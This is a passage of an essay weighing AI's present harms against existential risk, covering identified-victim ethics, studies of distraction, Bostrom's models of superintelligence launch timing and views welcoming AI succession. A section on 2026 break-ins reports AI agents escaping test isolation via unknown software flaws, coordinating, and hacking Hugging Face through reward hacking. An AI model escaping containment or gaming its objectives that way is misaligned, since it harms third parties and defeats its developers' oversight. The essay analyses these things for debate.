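Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the preference for helping an identified person over statistical victims in 2007 by giving people $5 and inviting them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about a thousand people in 2023, they found no difference. An earlier review of many such studies found only a very small effect, so the preference may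 be weaker than its fame suggests.

Philosophers disagree about whether we *should* favour identified victims. Suppose a mining company can rescue one trapped miner, or spend the same money on equipment that cuts the risk of death for each of 1,000 others by 0.3 percentage points. The equipment would save three lives on average. But if we compare people's prospects one at a time, as Frick's version of contractualism requires, the trapped man has much more to lose than anyone else. Critics reply that the three deaths will be just as real as his, and that we just don't know who will die. Norman Daniels thought that reasonable people could disagree about such cases and that a fair public process should decide them.

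AI doesn't fit the example neatly. We know who would die if AI killed everyone next year, including the mother's own children, but we don't know whether that will happen. Meanwhile, many present harms have statistical victims. A woman may never find out that a biased program ranked her job application too low, and a law against such programs would protect next year's applicants, whom nobody can name yet.

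Comparing people one at a time favours present victims when the alternative is a small cut in existential risk. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, $10 billion of AI safety work is worth paying for if it lowers the risk by one in 50,000. That would give a ten-year-old with 75 years ahead of her about 13 extra hours of life on average. The same money could give $10,000 each to a million people who had lost work to AI, and any one of them has a stronger claim to the payment than the child has to her 13 hours. But if we add the benefits together, the safety work saves 160,000 lives on average, which most people would think worth more than a million payments of $10,000.

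The comparison changes if a measure, such as a treaty, could remove a 10% risk. Such a risk shortens the child's life by seven and a half years on average, and few of the harms on Gebru's list are as bad as that.

People a company has already harmed also have a claim to redress. If its work has traumatised someone, the company owes her treatment whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%. This is a strong reason for courts to hold companies responsible, but not a guide to how a government should divide its research budget.

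### Harm to people who are already badly off

Margaret Mitchell signed the DAIR statement and is now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*, she explains that biased systems tend to hurt people whom society already treats badly, because these people appear less often in the data and so the systems serve them worse. In American healthcare, she says, the systems fail more often for women, especially Black women.

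Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren’t binary* that research on existential risk mostly expresses a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, while research on present harms gives more weight to people who are worse off. Philosophers call the second view prioritarian.

Extinction would also kill the worst-off. Suppose a benefit to someone in the poorest tenth of humanity counts five times as much as the same benefit to anyone else, and that all the present harms fall on that tenth. Preventing those harms then counts five times as much as before, and preventing extinction counts 1.4 times as much (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), because a tenth of the people it saves are in the poorest tenth. The weighting therefore makes preventing present harms about 3.6 times as important relative to preventing extinction. This could settle a close comparison, but estimates of what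 existential risk work achieves differ by factors of hundreds.

Justice is also about who decides. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks shouldn't be dismissed, but objects to people in rich countries ranking them first while poorer countries such as Kenya already suffer from misinformation campaigns. This is a good reason to include those countries in the decision. They might still rank extinction risk highly, since their populations are young and would lose more years of life per person.

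### How much depends on the probability

If the chance of extinction is negligible, present harms should come first on almost any moral view, without any need to argue about identified victims. Bristow and his co-authors suggest that disagreement about this chance may be one of the root differences between the two groups. Researchers who focus on present harms mostly think AI beyond human control is impossible or extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has called the danger a "ghost story".

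Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that the danger follows from a few claims that are hard to dismiss. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if nothing could surpass it. Engineers may build a system that does so fairly soon, and a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including one that conflicts with human welfare. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly in safety research, complains that critics rarely explain which of these claims is wrong. He calls it reckless to assume that such systems are decades away. That seems fair, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to say how high the risk is.

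Müller and Spielkamp add that some routes to disaster may get too little attention because they are harder to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. If so, protecting rights now would also lower existential risk. But to show that protecting rights lowers the risk more than safety research does, they would need the kind of estimate that they think nobody can make.

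People who prioritize AI's present harms mainly object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people. That objection doesn't affect the case based on danger to people alive today, but their doubts about the probability of extinction do.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that concentrating on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation people need now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether ordinary readers are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

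One group in each experiment read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

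The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

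| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

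Only the drop of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim. Perhaps losing a job seems less serious to people who have just read about everyone dying. But the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment, where participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

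These results are good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants answered soon after reading and could rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with time for only one bill must choose which danger to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

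Häggström points out that attention needn't be a fixed quantity, because worry about extinction could make people take all of AI's effects more seriously. He cites preliminary evidence that research and campaigning on present harms gained attention and money during 2023, after extinction had been in the news. But ChatGPT was also spreading that year, so this work might have gained even more without the talk of extinction.

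### Does the fear serve the companies?

Müller and Spielkamp think a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, business continues, and if it doesn't, humanity will be extinct and profits won't matter. Meanwhile, the companies can fund safety research and look responsible. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that discussing what a future machine might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

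After the warnings of September 2026, the case that such warnings hurt AI companies is at least as strong as the case that they serve as marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that politicians responded by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. That response would make the warnings bad marketing. Companies probably gain from vague talk about how powerful their products are and lose from demands to stop building them. Neither effect is evidence about whether the danger is real.

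### Where the two concerns meet

Some people worry about both the present harms of AI and existential risk. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* describes Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind because he thought a contract with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also worries about AI systems escaping human control.

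Many measures would also help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. DAIR asked that companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do, and someone who fears extinction has reason to want the same. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023) that people should assess particular risks separately from the politics around them. They warned that otherwise society might manage neither kind of risk.

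But the two concerns sometimes compete. When the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies could deal better with bias and lost jobs. But in February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. An institute expert who is testing whether a model can help build a weapon isn't testing whether it treats job applicants fairly, so someone has to decide which work comes first.

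### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Before that year, critics could say that AI had escaped its makers' control only in tests and stories. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), outside investigators found that more than 1,000 agents had exploited at least one previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolation, then worked out how to communicate and divide up the work. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic later disclosed four break-ins by its own agents, and Meta one.

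Hugging Face is an identified victim of AI that acted against its developer's wishes, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative. The incidents also support one step in the argument for existential risk, that a capable system may pursue a goal in ways its makers didn't intend.

The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power or feared being switched off. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises a popular account that described the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. She points out that OpenAI, in its own investigation, attributed their behaviour to extreme persistence and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the developers didn't intend. This matters less for safety than it may seem, because a system could do enormous damage without feeling anything. But breaking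 into a website is much easier than overpowering everyone who would try to stop the system. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and the chance of extinction can't be calculated from the incident.

People also disagree about whom to blame. Olson says that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argues that such incidents are evidence of poor testing and containment by developers, not evidence that the software has a will. She wants compulsory testing before release, mandatory incident reporting, and liability for foreseeable harm. These measures would help the next company in Hugging Face's position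 and give developers a reason to fix dangerous behaviour while the damage is still small. They wouldn't be enough if developers don't know how to control a much more capable system.

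## The case that ordinary values favour building AI sooner

Compulsory testing would slow AI development a little, and a pause or a ban would slow it a lot. People would go on dying during the delay. A mother who fears AI because she loves her family may have a father with fifteen years left to live. If a more advanced AI could cure whatever is going to kill him, that same love gives her a reason to want it soon.

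In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want developers to launch a superintelligence. In 2003, he had argued that safety matters far more than speed because extinction would prevent all future lives. Here he counts only how long and how well existing people live. On that basis, he finds that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe and delay the launch only briefly to reduce it.

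### An operation for a fatal condition

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. A superintelligence that did what people intended might cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It might also help prevent wars and pandemics.

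He therefore compares building AI to risky surgery. His example is a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live for several months without an operation, with a small but growing risk each day of a fatal attack. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how much he would gain, and whether a better surgeon might be available later. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses the operation is still in danger, because he is still ill.

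The comparison with the patient fits some people much better than others. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, and a ten-year-old in a rich country has about 75, so few of us are as desperate as the patient. How much this matters depends on how many extra years people could gain.

### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never. It uses these quantities:

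- x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once.
- m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence.
- m₁ is their chance of dying each year after a successful launch.
- q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

Someone whose chance of dying is the same every year can expect to live 1 ÷ m more years, so a yearly chance of 2.5% gives 40 years. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀ to each person, in years weighted by quality. Launching is worth q₁/m₁, but only if it doesn't kill them, which has a probability of 1 − x. Launching is better when

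(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

and solving this for x gives the rule:

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀)

Bostrom gets 40 years by taking the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. For life after the launch, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years if it never rose. If those years are no better than the ones we have now, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, it is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The limits are higher if life also gets better, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows:

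| Expected years after launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

At a 97% risk, a person's life expectancy is still about 40 years, but they now have a 97% chance of dying today and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom told a critic that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

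Old and young people also have conflicting interests, which the average obscures. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it didn't kill them. The mother's father, with 15 years left, would gain expected years of life from a launch at any risk below 20/35, or 57%. Her ten-year-old, with 75 years left, would gain only if the risk were below 20/95, or 21%. At a risk of 40%, a launch would therefore benefit the grandfather at the child's expense.

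If AI offered 1,400 years of life, this conflict would nearly disappear, because the highest acceptable risk would be 99% for the grandfather and 95% for the child. So the claim that almost everyone alive should accept a very high risk depends on AI adding centuries to human life. If it added only decades, people's interests would differ widely by age.

### How long to wait

Developers can also delay the launch to make the system safer. In the next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Suppose the risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it annually. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by one percentage point, to 9%. But 2.5% of people in the model die each year, so on average people lose more by waiting than they gain, and the best choice is to launch at once.

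If the risk is 50%, the first year of research removes five points and is well worth waiting for. People should keep waiting until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 when research removes a tenth a year. This comes to 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far from 50%. Faster progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, the wait would be only 1.7 years, because the work would soon be done. If it removed just 1% a year, there would be too little to wait for, and people should launch at a risk of 50%.

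But the model overstates the harm of short waits. Its 2.5% annual death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The model's rate is too high because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, when most people are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon. At the real death rate, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from about 19% to about 6%. Someone who starts from a 10% risk should then want to wait a few years rather than launch at once. The correction is smaller for long waits, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

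### Years that count for less

In both models, a year of life in the 34th century is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, even their own, so Bostrom tries discounting later years by 3% annually. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at today's value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never, falls from 97% to 44%.

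Discounting also brings back the conflict within the family. Suppose the grandfather would otherwise live 15 more years and the child 75. With 1,400 years on offer and a 3% discount, he should accept a risk of up to 63%, but the child only about 8%, because her normal lifespan already covers most of the years that count for much. At a 10% risk, they would disagree. One can object that it is irrational to care less about a year of your life just because it comes later. If that is right, the higher limits apply again.

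Extra years may also be worth less the more of them you already have. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them. He models this with a curve from health economics on which the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. The curve is gentle enough that someone who followed it would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of dying at once to double their remaining years. Many parents of young children would surely refuse that gamble too.

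The prospect of a better life after AI is launched favours launching sooner, because waiting postpones that life. But this effect soon levels off. Once the expected life is very good, the main concern is surviving to enjoy it, so a life ten thousand times better justifies little more haste than one ten times better.

The table gives the best delay in each version of the model if safety research removes a tenth of the risk every year.

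| What people value | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The same, discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, and each extra year worth a little less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

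The starting risk makes far more difference than the values do. Two people who want quite different things from life but agree that the risk is 50% would wait between 7 and 11 years, whereas two who want the same things would disagree about whether to wait at all if one put the risk at 5% and the other at 50%. Values matter more when safety progress is slow. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year and the starting risk is 50%, someone who counts all years equally should launch at once, while someone who discounts them by 3% should wait 29 years.

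### The worse off, and the people who love them

Giving priority to people who are badly off seems to favour building AI sooner. The old and the sick can't wait long for a cure, and the poor and miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian should want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

But this depends on who counts as badly off. Many people think it is much worse to die at ten than at eighty, because the old person has already had a full life. On this view the child has the stronger claim, and a risky launch could deprive her of a full life. Bostrom agrees that this "full cup" view would justify a significantly longer wait, but he rejects it. He suspects that extra years after seventy seem unattractive because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites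 a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

That study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to prolong their own.

Bostrom considers this kind of concern and guesses that its effects roughly cancel out, since a grandfather may want to wait for his grandchild's sake but his daughter may want to hurry for her father's. For the mother's household, the simple rule gives a figure in between. She has 40 years left, her father has 15 and her two children have 75 each, for a total of 205. If superintelligence gave each of them 20 more years, the household as a whole would gain at any risk below 80/285, or 28%.

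That sum counts every year equally, whoever lives it. Many grandparents would gladly give up their last years to protect a child, and few would want the child to take a serious risk for their sake. If the adults put the children first, the household's limit is the same as the children's, 21%.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

In the models so far, developers can launch at any time, but in reality they must first build the system. Bostrom therefore divides the time before a launch into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, developers have a system capable enough to launch but hold it back. Researchers can then test it directly and use it to speed up their work.

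He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second phase. In one of his scenarios, a capable system arrives in five years, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system arrives, research removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before slowing again. The risk falls by nearly half in those sixteen months, which would take more than twelve years at the earlier rate.

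A short pause at that point is therefore worth much more than the same pause now. In this scenario, if the risk of AI killing everyone is 20% today, the best pause lasts about nine months and the risk at launch is about 9%. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and the risk at launch is about 20%.

The model can even favour speeding up. Suppose the risk today is 20% and developers could build the capable system at once instead of in five years. In the model, they should do so, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come about four and a half years sooner, at a risk of roughly 10.5% instead of 9.4%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers reach the capability quickly, then take time before using it.

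Developers could also base the launch date on test results. In a version of the model where nobody knows the starting risk, developers launch a system early if it keeps passing its tests and delay it if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

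This argument depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose for illustration, because nobody has measured them. It also holds only if a capable system can do no great harm while its developers are studying it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment, so a dangerous system could do harm before it is launched.

A pause would also be hard to maintain. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company slowing down to take extra precautions, because this needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A longer pause would need an agreement among rivals or a government order, and he lists many ways these could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, chips and algorithms might keep improving until AI advanced in a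 dangerous leap, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

For these reasons, he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The analysis also doesn't settle how to handle AI development now, because a government that can't speed up the first phase safely, or arrange a pause in the second, doesn't face the choice in the model.

### Deaths during a delay

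Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. His main argument for developing AI faster is that a delay would also postpone the medicine AI could discover, and people whom that medicine would have saved would die in the meantime. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against treating AI as a special case. We judge housing policy and medical decisions by weighing their benefits and harms, but many effective altruists think AI needs a different framework because it threatens humanity's existence. The post traces that idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

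We can compare the deaths from delay with the deaths from extinction without any special framework. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it was launched. During a year's delay, 62 million people would die. Extinction would kill 8 billion, so each percentage point of risk adds 80 million expected deaths. On these figures, which favour speed as much as possible, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would give each person only 20 more years, those who died during the delay would lose much less, and a reduction of about 0.3 percentage points would be enough.

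If the risk is 20% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, delaying AI for that year saves far more lives than it loses. If the risk is 1%, the same research lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, and the delay loses more lives than it saves. One reader who defended Bostrom's paper on these grounds admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. A parent who shares that reader's values but thinks the risk is 20% should therefore want a delay.

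The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom describes it, a planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a fixed chance of extinction every year, and has to decide when to stop. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The planner should also tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates.

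An example with invented inputs shows why. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Running the AI for another year raises what they can spend in every later year by 10%, but it also carries a 1% chance of losing all those years. The gain outweighs the risk until people value a year of life at ten times a year's spending. They eventually reach that point, because as they get richer they have more to live for and less need of extra money.

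If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should stop taking the risk after 40 years, when incomes are 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Most people would value a second house less than their first, but someone who enjoys life wants next year about as much as this one. So ordinary people have more reason to gamble on AI to live longer than to get richer.

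### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper that life expectancy leaves out much of what people care about. He wrote that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison left no room for the patient's own wishes, because a planner adding up years of life would choose when to operate.

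Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He pointed out that the paper discusses concern for one's children, and said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He added that AI might make the world easier to understand, since most people can't explain the devices they already use. The patient would still make the final decision about the operation, and knowing the odds would help him.

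These answers are reasonable, but the model still omits one of the mother's main reasons for caution, which is that she wants her church, her country and the human race to outlast her. Another reader showed how much this matters by imagining an AI that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, so the simple model rates this as slightly better than never launching, and exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the 1,400 years.

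Nearly everyone would call that offer monstrous. Yet anyone who wants humanity to survive should find the gamble worse in one respect, because the offer would leave 240 million people alive and the gamble would probably leave none. Bostrom replied that killing some people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the killing would create a terrible inequality between the living and the dead. He may well be right on both points, but the model doesn't include these moral considerations, and if we add them we should also add the mother's wish for humanity to continue.

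Even a small concern for later generations changes the results. The reader who imagined the 97% offer also supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own years should launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32%, and can expect to live 774 years. If they give up 77 of those years, they can wait almost 22 years and halve the risk of extinction to about 16%.

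It would also be a problem if every generation reasoned this way. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had found a potion with a 5% chance of letting them all live 1,400 years and a 95% chance of ending the human race. By the rule, they should have drunk it, and we would almost certainly not exist. Most of us think they would have had no right to take that chance. Bostrom has said he would endorse the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible view, not as a complete account of ethics. He added that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible people, though how much people care about humanity's future is disputed.

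### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery comparison also assumes there is no other treatment. DaystarEld, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected that progress in biology might let people who are now thirty or forty live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom's paper includes a scenario in which death rates collapse just as a capable system arrives, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. DaystarEld found this a strange gap in a paper that models the rate of safety research in such detail.

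If the choice is to launch now or never, a treatment that slows ageing without superintelligence changes little. Someone who could expect to live 100 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it should still accept a risk of up to 93%. But if launch can be delayed, people who will live longer have more time to wait. In the scenario where a capable system arrives in five years and the risk today is 50%, the fall in death rates from such a treatment lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom adds that confidence in a future breakthrough could also justify waiting. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

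He replied that longevity research has so far been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That would be a reason to develop narrower medical tools first. The mother could then hope for a cure for her father without anyone launching a system that might kill her children. Whether such tools would be enough is a scientific question, and nobody in the exchange gave a forecast.

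### Servitude, and lives for the few

Under the rule, death is the worst possible outcome. One reader argued that a failed launch could be much worse, because the people who control a superintelligence might make it obey only them and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, and that even selfish rulers might help the poor if doing so were nearly free. The first reader doubted that powerful people want only money, since some also enjoy being obeyed.

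The rule also extends to such cases. If a failed launch meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a good year is good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 49%. If each year were ten times as bad, it would fall to about 9%. Bostrom also points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. If so, people could accept a higher chance of building one.

A successful launch might also benefit only some people. If one person in ten got the 20 extra years, the average person's life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42, and the highest risk worth taking would be under 5% instead of 33%. The mother should ask both whether the treatment will work and who will be able to afford it. With 1,400 years for one person in ten, the limit is still 77%, but only because those few people gain so much. Someone who expected not to benefit would have no reason to accept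 any risk.

### People who don't want to live for centuries

Many people wouldn't want a much longer life. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American adults said they would not choose treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond. Some religious people see a natural death as part of God's plan, and in old stories, people who seek immortality usually fail or suffer for it.

For someone who wants no extra years, m₁ and m₀ in the rule are effectively the same, so the highest risk they should accept is 1 − q₀/q₁. That is about 17% if life after the launch would be a fifth better, and 50% if it would be twice as good. If superintelligence would only replace a life they already like with a strange one, they should accept no risk.

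Bostrom's reply to the full-cup view also applies here. People who say they don't want to reach 120 may be picturing decades in a nursing home, and might answer differently if they could stay as healthy as they were at 25, with their friends still alive. But it would be presumptuous to assume they would all change their minds, and the calculation is supposed to be about what is good for them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström turns this into an objection to the whole approach. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. One could reply that people are confused about their interests and would see that the bargain is good if they thought it through. Häggström calls that paternalism, and says he could accept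 some kinds but not one that may kill everyone. He also faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

Häggström is just as unhappy with the paper's framing. If critics call its conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that they follow from one moral perspective and aren't his recommendations. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and insists that a philosopher is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first. He fears that the heads of AI companies will read the paper as permission to go faster.

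Kulveit expected much the same, and Bostrom granted that people might well quote the paper that way. Marginal Revolution's post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) introduced the paper to the blog's readers by quoting its abstract, which contains the surgery comparison and the advice about the harbour, but not the sentence that disclaims any particular policy.

Bostrom's defence is that his earlier papers did the same for the opposite perspective, working out what follows if all possible future people count. Philosophers often examine one view at a time, and reasonably so. But the paper also says outright that building AI is like surgery rather than Russian roulette, which is true only if humanity's survival has no value beyond the years that living people would lose.

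## Views on which replacement by AI is acceptable

Anyone who wants humanity to outlast the people now living has to decide what should continue. If AI systems carried on our science, music and arguments after the last human died, most people would still think that everything they cared about had ended. A few influential people in AI think instead that AI systems could be worthy successors, so the end of human control, or even of human beings, need not be a disaster. On this question, the mother's ordinary values make her more worried about AI than some impartial views would.

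AI succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the main inhabitants or rulers of the world. In a Wall Street Journal essay described in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, David A. Price calls the people who accept it "cheerful apocalyptics". Price already knew optimists who expected to align AI with human interests and doomers who wanted to stop it, but these people asked what the big deal was. Price calls this a niche position in the AI world, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. But Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Qureshi summarises, points out that very few people can build the most advanced systems, so their personal beliefs could affect everyone. Sun is troubled that prominent figures can't agree that humans should stay in control.

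Succession need not involve killing. AI systems might run governments and companies while people lived comfortably and had as many children as they liked, or they might kill everyone. Someone can accept humans losing control and still regard killing them as mass murder, though some people who welcome succession have blurred the distinction between the two.

### AI systems as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that advanced AI systems would literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AI systems to fit into human society, so they are giving them tendencies to value things like friendship, art, law and liberty,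 which the systems would pass on to the AIs they build. Hanson compares this to settling space. The settlers might outnumber the people on Earth and could even attack them, but he thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone here for that reason.

Hanson wants someone to come after us. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, he and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss Scheffler's infertile world, and he agrees it would be horrifying. AI succession doesn't horrify him in the same way because he counts AI systems as the next generation.

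He also says that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones. But that isn't the mother's reason for loving her children, so it doesn't give her a reason to love an AI. Inheriting our culture doesn't guarantee that an AI will behave well either, since even a son can murder his parents.

Hanson doesn't expect AI to kill everyone soon. In 2023, he thought AI was at least decades away from replacing people in most job tasks, and that developers monitored their agents closely enough to make a sudden murderous turn unlikely. The break-ins of 2026 make his confidence in the monitoring harder to share. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he adds that future humans might also have unfamiliar values and seize power violently, and asks why we should fear AI systems more. He thinks law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace today. But people enforce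 the law, and they can do so partly because others need their labour and their votes. If AI systems did all the work and controlled most of the weapons, the law would protect people only as long as those systems chose to obey it.

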